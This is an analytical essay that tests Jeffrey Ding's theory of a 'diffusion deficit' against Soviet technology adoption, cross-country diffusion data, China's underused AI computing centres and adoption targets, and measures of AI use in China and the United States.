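Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, defines innovation capacity as a state's ability to produce breakthroughs that are new to the world, and diffusion capacity as its ability to spread and adopt innovations through its economy, wherever they came from. A state has a diffusion deficit when it is much better at inventing than at adopting innovations. Ding argues in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) that such a state is less likely to sustain its rise than its inventions suggest.

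The theory concerns general-purpose technologies such as steam power, electricity and computing, which have uses in most industries and keep improving for decades. According to the rival view, leading-sector theory, a country gets ahead by dominating a fast-growing new industry, as Germany did with chemicals before 1914. Ding thinks one industry is too small to raise a whole economy's productivity for long.

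General-purpose technologies spread slowly because everything around them has to change. In an interview with Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, Ding gave the example of electricity. A steam-powered factory drove all its machines from one engine through shafts and belts. Electricity raised productivity only when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. They also needed power stations to supply the current. Ding puts the usual delay at four or five decades.

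He gives most weight to engineers of ordinary ability, who can fit a new technology to a particular mill or office. In his account, Britain industrialised first because its mechanics had more technical skill on average than its rivals' mechanics. Germany led in chemistry, but the United States overtook Britain, partly because universities across the United States taught practical mechanical engineering. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s but trained too few software engineers to spread computers through its economy.

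| Capacity | Ding's indicators |
|---|---|
| Innovation | Research spending, scientific papers, patents, quality of the top three universities, research spending of the top three firms |
| Diffusion | Links between businesses and universities, firms' use of cloud computing and industrial robots, access to and use of information technology, number of universities able to train ordinary AI engineers |

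Some of the diffusion indicators, such as the number of universities, are still inputs. Others, such as cloud computing, show how widely firms adopted an earlier technology, as Henseke's measure of computer use does.

In testimony to the US Senate (*National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*), Ding (2023) sorted indicators from the 2020 Global Innovation Index into innovation and diffusion groups and averaged each country's world rankings in each group. The United States averaged 11.9 on innovation and 26.9 on diffusion, and China averaged 13.8 and 47.2. Both countries rank worse on diffusion, so whether a country has a diffusion deficit depends on how large a gap an analyst accepts as normal.

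Ding also cites the economist Michelle Alexopoulos, who found that measures of how widely information about new products and processes spread tracked later productivity better than research spending and patenting did. Her finding is better evidence than a set of national histories for the claim that adoption-related measures forecast growth, but it doesn't show which countries will adopt a given technology.

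### Soviet inputs and Soviet use

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, and by 1970 it spent a larger share of its national product on research and development than any other country. American policymakers worried that it was producing about twice as many science PhDs as the United States.

The Soviet Union's record on using technology was much worse. Ding cites a comparison of several countries across nine technological domains that ranked the Soviet Union first for pioneering innovations and last for adopting them throughout the economy. In 1969 the CIA concluded that no major branch of Soviet industry matched the United States or Western Europe in the average level of technology in use. The CIA was comparing averages, so the best Soviet plants may still have been as good as Western ones.

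Soviet electrification fits the theory badly. The government adopted a national electrification plan in 1920, and official figures show generation rising from about 5 billion kilowatt-hours in 1928 to about 740 billion in 1970, a little under half the American total. Soviet industry electrified fast, although many collective farms still had no electricity in the early 1950s. A ministry can build a power station and connect a factory to it without the factory's manager having to seek the change. These figures measure only how much power was generated, though, and a factory can consume a lot of power while using it badly.

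Computers spread less well. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the United States ahead in every field of general-purpose digital computing, by at least three years in internal memory and by more than ten in high-performance magnetic storage. The agency expected the lead to grow slightly during the rest of the decade. These gaps show how advanced Soviet equipment was, but are only indirect evidence of how many enterprises used it. The storage gap probably mattered most for routine work such as payrolls and stock records, which depends on large files.

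Robots are the clearest example of the contrast between how many machines the Soviet Union had and how much it actually used them. By 1980 it had 6,000 industrial robots, over 20% of the world's total, according to Gateway to Russia's *What were the first Soviet robots like?*. The share is rough because countries defined robots differently, but an index based on installed robots would have ranked the Soviet Union near the top. *The application of industrial robots in the Soviet engineering industry*, a review of the programme, describes impressive growth but also many problems in getting factories to adopt the robots and use them effectively.

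*Robotophobia hits Russia* (1983), a summary in the New Zealand newspaper The Press of a report in the Communist Party's paper *Pravda*, describes how factories treated automated machinery in general. Some did not install new technology even when offered it. Others switched off many functions of electronically controlled machines and kept the same number of staff to work the mechanical parts by hand.

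### Why factories avoided new methods

Soviet planners set each factory an output target, and managers earned bonuses for meeting it. Suppose a plant has to make 12,000 tractors a year, and a new production line would raise output by 10% but stop work for six weeks during installation. The plant loses about 1,400 tractors during installation, so the manager misses the target and the bonus that year. Once the line is running, the planners raise the target to 13,200, which economists call the ratchet effect. A Western manager faced the same six weeks of lost output, but also had competitors who might install the line first and take the customers.

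Soviet research institutes were mostly separate from factories and answered to the Academy of Sciences or a ministry. An institute could fulfil its plan by delivering a design or prototype, and it had little to gain from sending engineers to a plant for months to get it working. bne IntelliNews' *Russia's robot industry struggles* reports, for example, that Soviet scientists built robots for emergencies and space flight as prototypes, with no intention of mass-producing them. Ding attributes part of the American advantage in earlier technologies to closer contact between researchers, entrepreneurs and engineers.

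Planners also set targets for new technology, but counting installed machines was much easier than checking whether they were working. A factory could meet an automation target with a machine running with half its functions off. The incentives alone would have produced this behaviour, though the psychological conservatism that *Pravda* blamed among managers and workers may have contributed. A party newspaper could criticise attitudes more easily than the planning system. AI forecasters face the same problem when they count licences or chips bought.

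### Arrival and intensity of use

The Soviet case is one country's history, but economists have also assembled records of many technologies across most of the world. They distinguish two quantities that people often combine under the word "adoption". The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, and intensity is how much the country uses the technology after it arrives.

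The standard method fits a curve to each country's use of each technology over time. In a simplified form,

log of use = a + b × t + c × ln(t − τ − D)

where t is the year, τ the year of invention and D the adoption lag. A larger D moves the curve to the right, so the country reaches every level of use later. A smaller a, which represents intensity, moves the whole curve down. Economists can estimate both from one curve because use grows quickly just after a technology arrives and then settles into a steadier trend. A curve that is still bending sharply indicates a recent arrival.

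The effect of late arrival shrinks with time, but the effect of low intensity does not. Suppose a technology invented in 1900 reaches one country in 1910 and another in 1930, with the same intensity in both and c equal to 1. In 1940 the late country uses 10/30, or 33%, as much as the early one. By 2000 it uses 70/90, or 78%, and the gap keeps closing. If the technology had instead reached both countries in the same year, but one used it at 47% of the other's intensity, the gap would not close.

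Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, covered 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the work to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. They also measured how intensively countries used each technology relative to 17 rich countries, including Japan, that they call Western, and allowed for the effect of income on demand. The table gives their averages for five technologies, with intensity converted from logarithms.

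| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag | Average intensity, Western countries = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles for spinning | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

The average intensity across all 25 technologies is 47%, but this includes the Western countries, so the average for the rest of the world is lower. The estimates depend on the model, and only 65% of country-technology pairs gave lags precise and plausible enough to keep.

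Newer technologies reach poor countries much sooner than old ones did, but the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries use them has widened. Non-Western countries use a technology about 0.5% less intensively, relative to Western ones, for each year later it was invented, which adds up to about 39% over a century. Comin and Mestieri calculate that these diffusion patterns account for 75% of the widening income gap between Western and non-Western countries since 1820.

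The date a technology arrives in a country is therefore a poor guide to how much that country will eventually use it. The Soviet Union is an extreme case, since it was often among the first to have a technology but used it little.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' rankings by level of adoption are very highly correlated across technologies. In separate work for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Comin and Hobijn found that the speed of adoption depended mainly on human capital, the type of government, openness to trade and whether the country had adopted the technology's predecessors. The role of human capital fits Ding's emphasis on skills, and the role of earlier technologies fits Henseke's finding that computer use is associated with AI use in European workplaces. Neither study tests Ding's further claim that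 invention is a poor guide to adoption, because both cover only adoption.

### Few cases and the benefit of hindsight

*The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) relies on two historical cases. The Soviet Union invented more than it adopted and then stagnated, while the United States before 1914 had the opposite pattern and went on to lead the world. Ding's book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, adds Britain, Japan and a statistical comparison of software skills and computerisation across a wider group of countries. These are still only a few national histories, and the outcome in each has several possible explanations. For example, Soviet growth also slowed because the country was running out of farm workers to move into industry and was spending heavily on its armed forces.

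Japan raises the same difficulty. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a discussion of Ding's book, the political scientist David Kang argued that Japan was never likely to catch the United States because its population was far smaller. Ding replied that the challenge was real, since Japanese income per head had peaked at around 85% of the American level in the early 1990s, and total output at 71%. Ding himself had listed fiscal and monetary policy among the reasons Japan stalled.

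Daniel Drezner, in the same discussion, objected that the theory is useful only in retrospect, since nobody can reliably tell in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen added that Ding judges which training systems are effective by whether diffusion happened. Ding accepted that he had not specified what an effective system looks like. He had a better answer on how to identify general-purpose technologies, pointing to Sergio Petralia's method of counting how many classes of patent use a technology's vocabulary. Ding has also cited research on job advertisements that found machine learning more likely to be general-purpose than 3D printing, nanotechnology or blockchain.

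Hindsight affects the choice of indicators too. In ChinaFile's *U.S. May Be Overstating China's Technological Prowess*, Ding said that diffusion indicators would have predicted America's rise in the late 19th century, but he applied them knowing that America had risen. An analyst in 1960 who chose electricity as the test of Soviet diffusion would have seen that generation had grown nearly sixtyfold in 32 years, and would probably have forecast success. To forecast failure, the analyst would have had to know that computers would matter more.

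The CIA's 1969 judgement is the best defence against this objection, because the agency compared the technology in use before the slowdown was obvious. Other evidence at the time suggested the opposite, and the agency's forecasts did not settle the matter. The historian Marc Trachtenberg recounts Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's charge that intelligence analysts misinformed presidents for thirty years about the size and growth of the Soviet economy. The CIA may have had the right indicator but given it too little weight.

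### Where the Soviet Union did deploy

The Soviet armed forces got new equipment in very large numbers. According to the CIA's *USSR Monthly Review* (1982), Soviet plants produced an average of 2,850 tanks a year between 1974 and 1980, compared with 870 in the United States, 900 tactical aircraft compared with about 580, and more than 22,000 surface-to-air missiles compared with 3,500. A CIA memorandum on the "paradox" of heavy Soviet investment in science and poor results noted that the military sector performed relatively better than the civilian one.

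Military and space programmes avoided several of the problems of civilian industry. The leadership gave them priority for materials and skilled staff, and military inspectors stationed in suppliers' plants could reject bad work. A single team could also launch a satellite without thousands of managers having to change how they worked, as computerising the economy required. Production figures somewhat overstate deployment because they do not show how well military units used or maintained the equipment.

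Ding told the Senate that his argument applies less to military power, prestige and control of supply chains, where measures of innovation may deserve priority. He added that a military can be the first to field an advanced system and still be slow to spread it through its branches. The Soviet record is a reason to forecast military and civilian AI deployment separately, because a state where technology spreads slowly through the economy can still have a few heavily funded programmes that work.

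### Whether software spreads as electricity did

The delays in Ding's cases may be a poor guide to AI, because electricity needed wires, generators and new factories, whereas anyone with a phone and a connection can open a chatbot. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo of the World Intellectual Property Organization, updates the historical work to cover 31 technologies, adding mobile networks and green energy. The average lag is 41 years, but it is only six years for the internet and two for 4G. Generative AI arrived faster still, with the United States' share of traffic falling from over 70% at launch to about 25% a month later.

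Poorer economies still lag far behind advanced ones in the digital technologies for which Fink and colleagues' data count devices or users. Their average intensity of use relative to advanced economies is about 50% for personal computers and 44% for the internet. Fink and colleagues report that poorer economies are catching up in the use of recent digital technologies, with relative intensities of 110% for 2G, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G, but these three figures count people within reach of a network, which is closer to access than to use. Anthropic's country figures show wide gaps for AI as well.

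Personal use of AI may spread as the internet did, arriving almost immediately but with lasting differences in how intensively people use it. Use by firms probably has more in common with electricity. A company can buy AI access in an afternoon, but it may then have to reorganise its records, retrain staff and change who approves what before output rises. Faster delivery over the internet does little about the obstacles that Cette and colleagues found in European industries, though AI might shorten the delay by cleaning data and connecting old systems itself, which electric motors could not do.

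## China: computing centres built ahead of demand

Ding developed the idea of a diffusion deficit with China in mind, and China's computing centres look like strong evidence for it. China has more AI computing power than any country except the United States, but in 2025 its AI computing centres used little more than a third of their available chip time. At the same time, China's largest AI companies could not get enough chips.

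### The building boom

In early 2022, before the chatbot boom, the central government launched Eastern Data, Western Compute. The plan sends computing that can wait to data centres in the west and keeps work that needs an instant response in the east, where most users live. The west offered a cool climate and more wind and solar power than its grid could use. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, shows that the largest clusters are in the regions that waste the most renewable power, and thinks Beijing wants them to absorb the surplus.

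After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, construction spread well beyond the plan. Local governments, state-backed firms and property speculators launched over 500 AI data centres in 2023 and 2024, according to EMARKETER's *From boom to bust*, and over 150 were operating when it was published. Shaanxi province, which the plan had not chosen as a hub, built 22 large data centres, hoping to become one. Jixi, a coal-mining city in the far north-east, signed a deal for a centre worth 14 billion yuan (about $2 billion), and Dong'e, a county in Shandong, planned one costing 1.5 billion yuan.

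Local officials wanted growth after the pandemic downturn, and a large project could help an official's career, according to TechSpot. *全国500座智算中心* (2026), an article on the business news site Huxiu (虎嗅), reports that higher authorities assessed local governments on money invested, racks installed and total computing power, while companies that might rent the chips cared about the price of an hour's use and the cost of running a model. A centre could therefore meet all of the government's targets without a single customer. Provinces added rent reductions, tax breaks and housing support, as The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* describes, and from 2023 several also issued vouchers that companies could spend on computing.

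Cheap power was a weaker reason to build in the west than it seemed. The Strategist reports power prices as low as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour for some western solar projects and as high as 0.43 yuan in some eastern regions. If an AI chip and its share of a server cost 200,000 yuan, last five years and draw 1.4 kilowatts around the clock, they lose 40,000 yuan in value and use about 12,300 kilowatt-hours each year. At those prices, the power costs about 5,300 yuan in the east and 2,300 in the west, which brings the yearly total to about 45,300 yuan in the east and 42,300 in the west, a saving of 6.5%. A western centre that sells 56% of its chip time therefore has the same cost per hour sold as an eastern centre that sells 60%.

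President Xi Jinping eventually rebuked local officials, asking whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles, but the pattern continued. Huxiu (虎嗅) reports that 119 of China's 293 prefecture-level cities name AI in their latest five-year plans. By June 2026 China had more than 500 AI computing centres in use and nearly 400 more under construction or planned.

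### How much of the capacity stood idle

The most repeated figure is that up to 80% of China's newly built computing resources are unused. It reached English readers mainly through Caiwei Chen's March 2025 investigation in MIT Technology Review. Chen interviewed contractors, project managers and an executive at a company that sells AI servers, but took the 80% from Chinese news outlets, as AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) shows. The figure is an upper limit and covers only new facilities, not the whole country. Che's *Tech war* (2024) cited a government-affiliated think tank that put use of privately held servers even lower, at under 5%, but for ordinary processors rather than AI chips.

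The best evidence comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. According to CAICT figures quoted by 虎嗅, China's AI computing centres supplied about 3.8 billion card-hours in 2025 (a card-hour is one AI chip available for one hour), and customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8%. The unused 63% is a large share, but well below 80%.

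Even this count probably omits a large part of the country's chips. A supply of 3.8 billion card-hours equals 434,000 chips running all year. Yet official capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.59 million PFLOPS (a PFLOPS is a million billion calculations per second), which would take about 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips, or more of a slower type. Capacity grew quickly during 2025, which explains some of the gap but probably not all. If the missing chips are mostly in clusters that large technology companies run for themselves, the true national rate was higher than 36.8%.

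The other common figure is 30%, and people often misread it. Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent Cloud, calculated it with a formula that 虎嗅's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026) reproduces:

useful computing = rated computing × efficiency × load

Chips run at an average of 0.6 of their rated speed (efficiency), and operators fill an average of 0.5 of their capacity with work (load). The product is 0.3, and the article concludes that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on computing is running idle. But on Zhang's numbers, only 50 yuan pays for idle chips. Another 20 pays for busy chips that run below their rated speed. Some of that loss occurs in every data centre, because rated speed is a theoretical maximum.

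| Measure | Figure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Racks with servers in them | 71.4%, June 2026 | Includes ordinary computing; a full rack may do no work |
| Card-hours that customers used | 36.8%, 2025 | Probably omits many companies' own clusters |
| Load × efficiency | About 30%, 2026 | Mixes idle chips with slow ones |

The first figure comes from an industry ministry briefing covered in IT之家's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026). Analysts who choose different rows of this table can reach very different conclusions. *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (郭, 2026), by a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, contrasts China's 36.8% with a vacancy rate of about 1% in North American data centres. But vacancy measures unrented space, so the comparable Chinese figure is the 28.6% of racks that stand empty. That gap is still very large, though smaller than the one between 1% and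 the 63% implied by the 36.8% figure.

Demand rose sharply in 2025 and 2026. China's daily AI use, measured in tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes), grew from 100 billion at the start of 2024 to 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and over 140 trillion in March 2026, according to National Data Administration figures quoted in CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026). Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors that almost no cards in its cloud servers were idle. One leading model company stopped taking new subscribers because it was near capacity, according to *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报).

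Economic Daily still gave 36.8% as the national rate in November 2026, although CAICT's count is for 2025. A newer national measurement would have to cover a much larger stock, since capacity had passed 2.5 million PFLOPS by the end of November, according to 中金在线's *算力服务行业：全国智算规模超250万PFLOPS* (2026). That is 57% more than at the end of 2025. Even if the rate had not moved, the amount of computing in use would therefore have grown by 57% too. The likeliest position in late 2026 is a national rate somewhere near 40%, with wide differences between centres, which 郭 sets out by size:

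| Type of centre | Utilisation | Finances |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 AI chips or more | 25–40%, with over 70% of racks filled | Six to eight years to recover the investment |
| About 1,000 chips, leading projects | 60–85% | Highly profitable |
| About 1,000 chips, most state-owned and western projects | 25–45% | Persistent losses |

The low range for the biggest clusters is hard to reconcile with Wu's remark about Alibaba. Wu may have meant that nearly every card was assigned work, while 郭's figure may reflect how heavily the cards were used. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) reports that Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai computing company, recommends for this reason reporting separate rates for chips in racks, chips allocated to customers and chips doing useful work.

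### Why installed capacity overstated usable capacity

Capacity is in the wrong places, but location explains less of the idleness than many accounts suggest. 郭 compares each region's share of AI computing capacity with market estimates of its share of demand:

| Region | Capacity | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| East | 55.9% | 74% |
| Centre | 10.6% | 12% |
| West | 32.6% | 11% |
| North-east | 0.9% | 3% |

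If total demand equalled total capacity but no work could move between regions, 21.6% of the country's capacity would be idle, all of it in the west. In practice, location alone would leave less than that idle, because some work does move between regions.

Delay, the usual explanation for why computing work stays in the east, rules out remote centres for only some uses. A signal between some inland sites and Shanghai takes up to 100 milliseconds, while the most urgent uses require 5. That is too slow for driverless cars and for cloud gaming, which CAICT says needs under 20 milliseconds. But a chatbot takes seconds to write an answer, so an extra tenth of a second would make little difference to the reader. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with cheap power and good access to Beijing, has attracted DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba. Chinese companies also rent computing in Malaysia, which is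 further away than most of the idle centres, though some of that computing serves customers outside China.

Malaysia's attraction is probably chips. American export controls restrict sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, and Chinese factories could make about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026 against demand for over 4.2 million, according to 虎嗅. Che reported that officials tacitly ordered many government-backed centres to prefer domestic chips. But AI software generally depends on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so a company that moves a model to another maker's chip has to rewrite and retest much of the code. 郭 finds that centres with Nvidia or Huawei chips are nearly full, while most of those with lesser brands are idle. Some top-end cards still sell for 70% of their original price after five years, so customers want computing, but not on the chips that many local governments bought.

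Many centres are also better suited to training models than to running them. Training takes thousands of linked chips for weeks, and it matters little where they are. Running a finished model, or inference, means answering many small requests, which rise by day and fall at night. CAICT writes that over 70% of demand still comes from training and that inference will take over later. However, its own footnote cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that inference would already make up 72.6% of China's AI computing in 2025, and 郭 puts training at a quarter, so the shift that planners expected has probably already happened.

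Inference also lowers the highest rate a centre can reach. If requests fill every chip for 12 hours a day and a fifth of them for the other 12, the centre runs at 60% even though it has no spare capacity at the peak. According to The Strategist, Beijing's standard for data centres is also 60%, and the government does not want new large ones in cities where existing centres run below 50%. The national rate of 36.8% is about two-fifths below the 60% standard.

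Some centres were idle because their staff could not run them well. Economic Daily describes a project where utilisation stayed low for a long time because the team did not know the chips' underlying software. Utilisation rose above 80% after the manufacturer sent engineers to work on site. The hardware had not changed, so a count of installed chips would have been the same before and after. The case illustrates, on a small scale, Ding's argument about ordinary engineers.

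Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, found that published estimates of China's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their own count of over 1,000 facilities came to 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. They also describe high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity, and found that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, takes up about a fifth of China's total capacity, nearly all of it rented. An index that adds up China's computing power counts a cluster with no customers the same as one that ByteDance fills.

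### Whether China has a diffusion deficit

Ding argues that analysts overrate China's prospects because they focus on innovation, where China does well, and neglect how widely Chinese businesses use new technology. In his comparison of 2020 rankings, the gap between innovation and diffusion was much bigger for China than for the United States. To estimate how many universities could train ordinary AI engineers, he counts those with at least one researcher who has published at a leading AI conference, and finds 159 in the United States and 29 in China.

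The computing centres partly fit Ding's theory. China could build hundreds of them quickly because each needed only a local government, a contractor and some chips. Using them depends on thousands of companies deciding to change how they work, which no local government can order. But Ding's indicators did not predict the main reasons the centres sat idle. Chip restrictions and a preference for domestic hardware left China with machines that its AI companies had good reason to avoid, even though those companies were short of computing power. Weak demand for AI would not produce empty centres and a shortage at the same time.

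His university indicator is also a doubtful measure of ordinary skill. Conference papers are evidence of research, but a college can teach people to install and maintain AI systems without publishing any. A count of conference authors would leave out most of the several hundred Chinese universities that have opened AI degrees since 2019. The 2020 rankings are older still and predate ChatGPT, and a diffusion score can change quickly when people can use a technology on their phones.

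The number of users is the strongest evidence that the gap is closing. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body that surveys internet use, counted 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, up from 249 million a year earlier. 中金在线 put the number above 700 million in November 2026. But Ding's argument is about businesses, and many Chinese businesses were slow to adopt cloud computing even though consumer services such as mobile payment and food delivery spread faster in China than almost anywhere else.

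Over 30% of China's larger manufacturers use AI. "Larger" means an annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million), so the group includes many medium-sized firms. In the EU, about one firm in seven used AI in 2024, but that figure includes smaller firms, which use AI less everywhere. The comparison suggests that Chinese factories are not far behind European ones, and perhaps ahead, though neither figure measures how deeply firms use AI.

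Token use is better evidence of depth. If 602 million people accounted for all 140 trillion tokens a day, each would use about 230,000, more than most people could read in that time. Much of the total must therefore come from software that calls AI models automatically to process documents, operate apps or run agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves). That looks like deployment by companies, but a few large technology firms could account for most of it, and the total doesn't show how many others have started.

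Chinese companies also publish many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download, adapt and run them on their own machines. A hospital or factory that will not send data to an outside service can still use AI, and pays no licence fee. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, city governments, hospitals and state firms across China announced that they had installed it. These announcements are not evidence that the model is being used, and firms in other countries can download the same models, so open weights alone do not give China an advantage. But they remove one of the costs that slowed adoption of earlier technologies.

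The evidence supports a narrower version of Ding's claim. Among the public, a Chinese deficit is now hard to see except in Microsoft's data. Among firms it may persist, but the best available numbers are too crude to measure it. China's idle centres mostly show that local governments badly misjudged the type and location of computing that companies would want.

### The AI Plus targets

Beijing has turned from building computing capacity to promoting its use. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the AI Plus plan to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public services and government. The plan aims for new-generation smart devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Few governments have set an adoption target, and this one is a better guide to what Beijing wants than a strategy that promises research funding.

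The target is difficult to check because the plan does not say whether the penetration rate is a share of people, households, firms or devices. The plan also groups phones that have an AI feature with agents that complete work on their own, and leaves the list open with "similar applications". In an invented example for 2027, 80% of new phones have AI features, 45% of phones in use have them, and 25% of phone owners use one each week. A ministry could cite the first figure as success, and a critic could cite the last as failure.

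Replacing old phones would raise the first two numbers whether or not anyone found the features useful. China could therefore meet its 2027 target almost automatically, just as Soviet factories met automation targets with machines they barely used. Local officials who built centres to satisfy a measure of installed racks have reason to treat an adoption rate the same way. Still, state firms and ministries generally act on central instructions, and their orders could fill some of the idle capacity. AI Plus will probably increase use, but officials would have to ask the same survey question every year to measure by how much.

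### Two estimates of how many people use AI

For mid-2025, Microsoft estimated that 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI. CNNIC's figure for the same time was 36.5% of the population.

| | Microsoft | CNNIC |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 15.4% of people aged 15 to 64 | 36.5% of the whole population |
| Users implied | About 150 million | About 515 million |
| Method | Data from Windows computers, scaled up for phones | Survey answers |
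| What counts | A visit to one of 19 AI tools | People's own reports of using generative AI |

The difference in the populations covered does not explain the gap between the two estimates. China has about 970 million people aged 15 to 64. If a fifth of CNNIC's users were outside that age range, the remaining 412 million would be 42% of the working-age population, and the gap would widen from 21 percentage points to 27.

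Coverage accounts for much more of it. Doubao, the ByteDance chatbot missing from Microsoft's list of tools, had 345 million monthly users by September 2026, according to Everlyn and colleagues. Microsoft's estimate implies that fewer than half as many people in China used any AI tool in mid-2025, though that was over a year earlier. Microsoft also estimates phone use from web traffic, which matters more in China because people there mostly reach AI through apps. Finally, it adjusts its estimates towards the world average, then around 15%, which may have produced part of China's 15.4%.

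CNNIC's figure has the opposite weakness, because people can say they use generative AI if they have seen an AI summary at the top of a search page or used an AI filter on a photograph. *By the end of 2025, China's intelligent computing power scale ranks second* (gmt8press, 2026) reports official counts by purpose. At the end of 2025, 457 million people used AI to answer questions, 288 million to make images or video, and 184 million as an assistant in daily life. These are about 33%, 20% and 13% of the population, against 43% for the broad count of 602 million. A strict definition of an AI user could by itself bring the official figure down to Microsoft's level.

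The share of people in China who used a chatbot at least monthly in mid-2025 was probably between the two estimates and closer to CNNIC's. Doubao's numbers are hard to reconcile with 15.4%, even allowing for rapid growth afterwards. CNNIC's estimate warrants some caution because CNNIC is a state body and China has an adoption target, but it was publishing these surveys before AI Plus existed.

The conclusion about China depends on which figure is used. By Microsoft's figure, the country with the second-largest stock of AI computing power has only average use, so its inputs predict use badly and Ding's deficit extends to the public. By CNNIC's count for December 2025, China would be one of the world's heavier users, level with the United Kingdom (42.2% in Microsoft's figures for early 2026) and well above the United States (31.3%). But that comparison uses a survey for China and computer data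 for the other countries. Surveys of Americans also find far more AI users than Microsoft does, so CNNIC's count should be compared with a US survey, and China's lead over the United States then disappears.

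## The United States: most computing power, 21st in use

American data centres have almost no vacant space, so the United States does not share China's problem of idle computing centres. But Microsoft has never ranked the country higher than 21st for public use of AI.

### Growing inputs and a middling rank

The American lead in computing power is still growing. Epoch AI estimates, reported by 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, that the United States received 78% of the AI computing power added worldwide in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% of that added since 2022. China holds about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of its AI computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. The Carnegie Endowment expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, which is about 2% of US national output, or roughly $3,000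 per working-age American.

The United States leads China by more in private AI investment than in model performance. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford figures reproduced on the website *US vs China*. In March 2026 the best American model was 2.7 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a site where people vote on competing answers. The investment figures exclude state money, which matters much more in China.

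Most of this capacity serves a world market. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most of these companies rent computing power to customers abroad or run services for them.

The table sets Microsoft's estimates beside a survey of Americans.

| Period | Microsoft's AI user share | World rank | Share who say they use generative AI |
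|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 26.3% | 23rd | 51.9% (second quarter) |
| Second half of 2025 | 28.3% | 24th | 55.9% (fourth quarter) |
| First quarter of 2026 | 31.3% | 21st | 57.9% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 33.0% | 21st | 61.8% |

Microsoft concluded from its late-2025 figures that leadership in innovation and infrastructure is critical but does not bring broad adoption by itself. Still, the third of working-age Americans who use AI number over 70 million, more than ten times the users in the United Arab Emirates, which ranks first by share.

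The exact American rank means little because several countries have nearly the same share. In late 2025 Denmark, Germany, Poland, Taiwan and the United States were all between 28.3% and 28.7%, so a change of half a point could have put the United States anywhere from 20th to 24th. When it rose to 21st in early 2026, it passed Denmark, Germany and Poland, and finished 0.3 points ahead of the lowest of the three. It is much clearer that the United States is well outside the top ten, since tenth-placed Qatar had a share of 41.8%.

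Microsoft attributes part of the low rank to uneven use within the country. It puts AI use at 32.9% in metropolitan counties, 21.7% in counties around small towns and 16.2% in rural ones. But about 86% of Americans live in metropolitan counties, so the United States would have moved up only two places, to 19th, if the whole country had used AI at the metropolitan rate in early 2026. Most of the gap with France or Norway must therefore come from lower use in American metropolitan areas.

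Trust in AI doesn't explain that gap either. Microsoft cites the Edelman Trust Barometer, an opinion survey, in which 32% of Americans trust AI, compared with 67% of people in the United Arab Emirates. Western Europe also averages 32%, yet several countries there rank far above the United States in AI use.

### American surveys

The last column of the table comes from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, a data series by Bick, Blandin and Deming that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes. They survey Americans aged 18 to 64 online and count people with jobs as users if they use generative AI either at work or outside it. People without jobs answer a single question. The share of users was 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024, and *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports 54.6% a year later.

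The survey figure has been 25 to 29 points above Microsoft's throughout. The difference in age range explains little of this gap. Americans aged 15 to 17 are about 6% of the working-age population, so even if none of them used AI, including them would lower the latest survey figure only from 62% to 58%.

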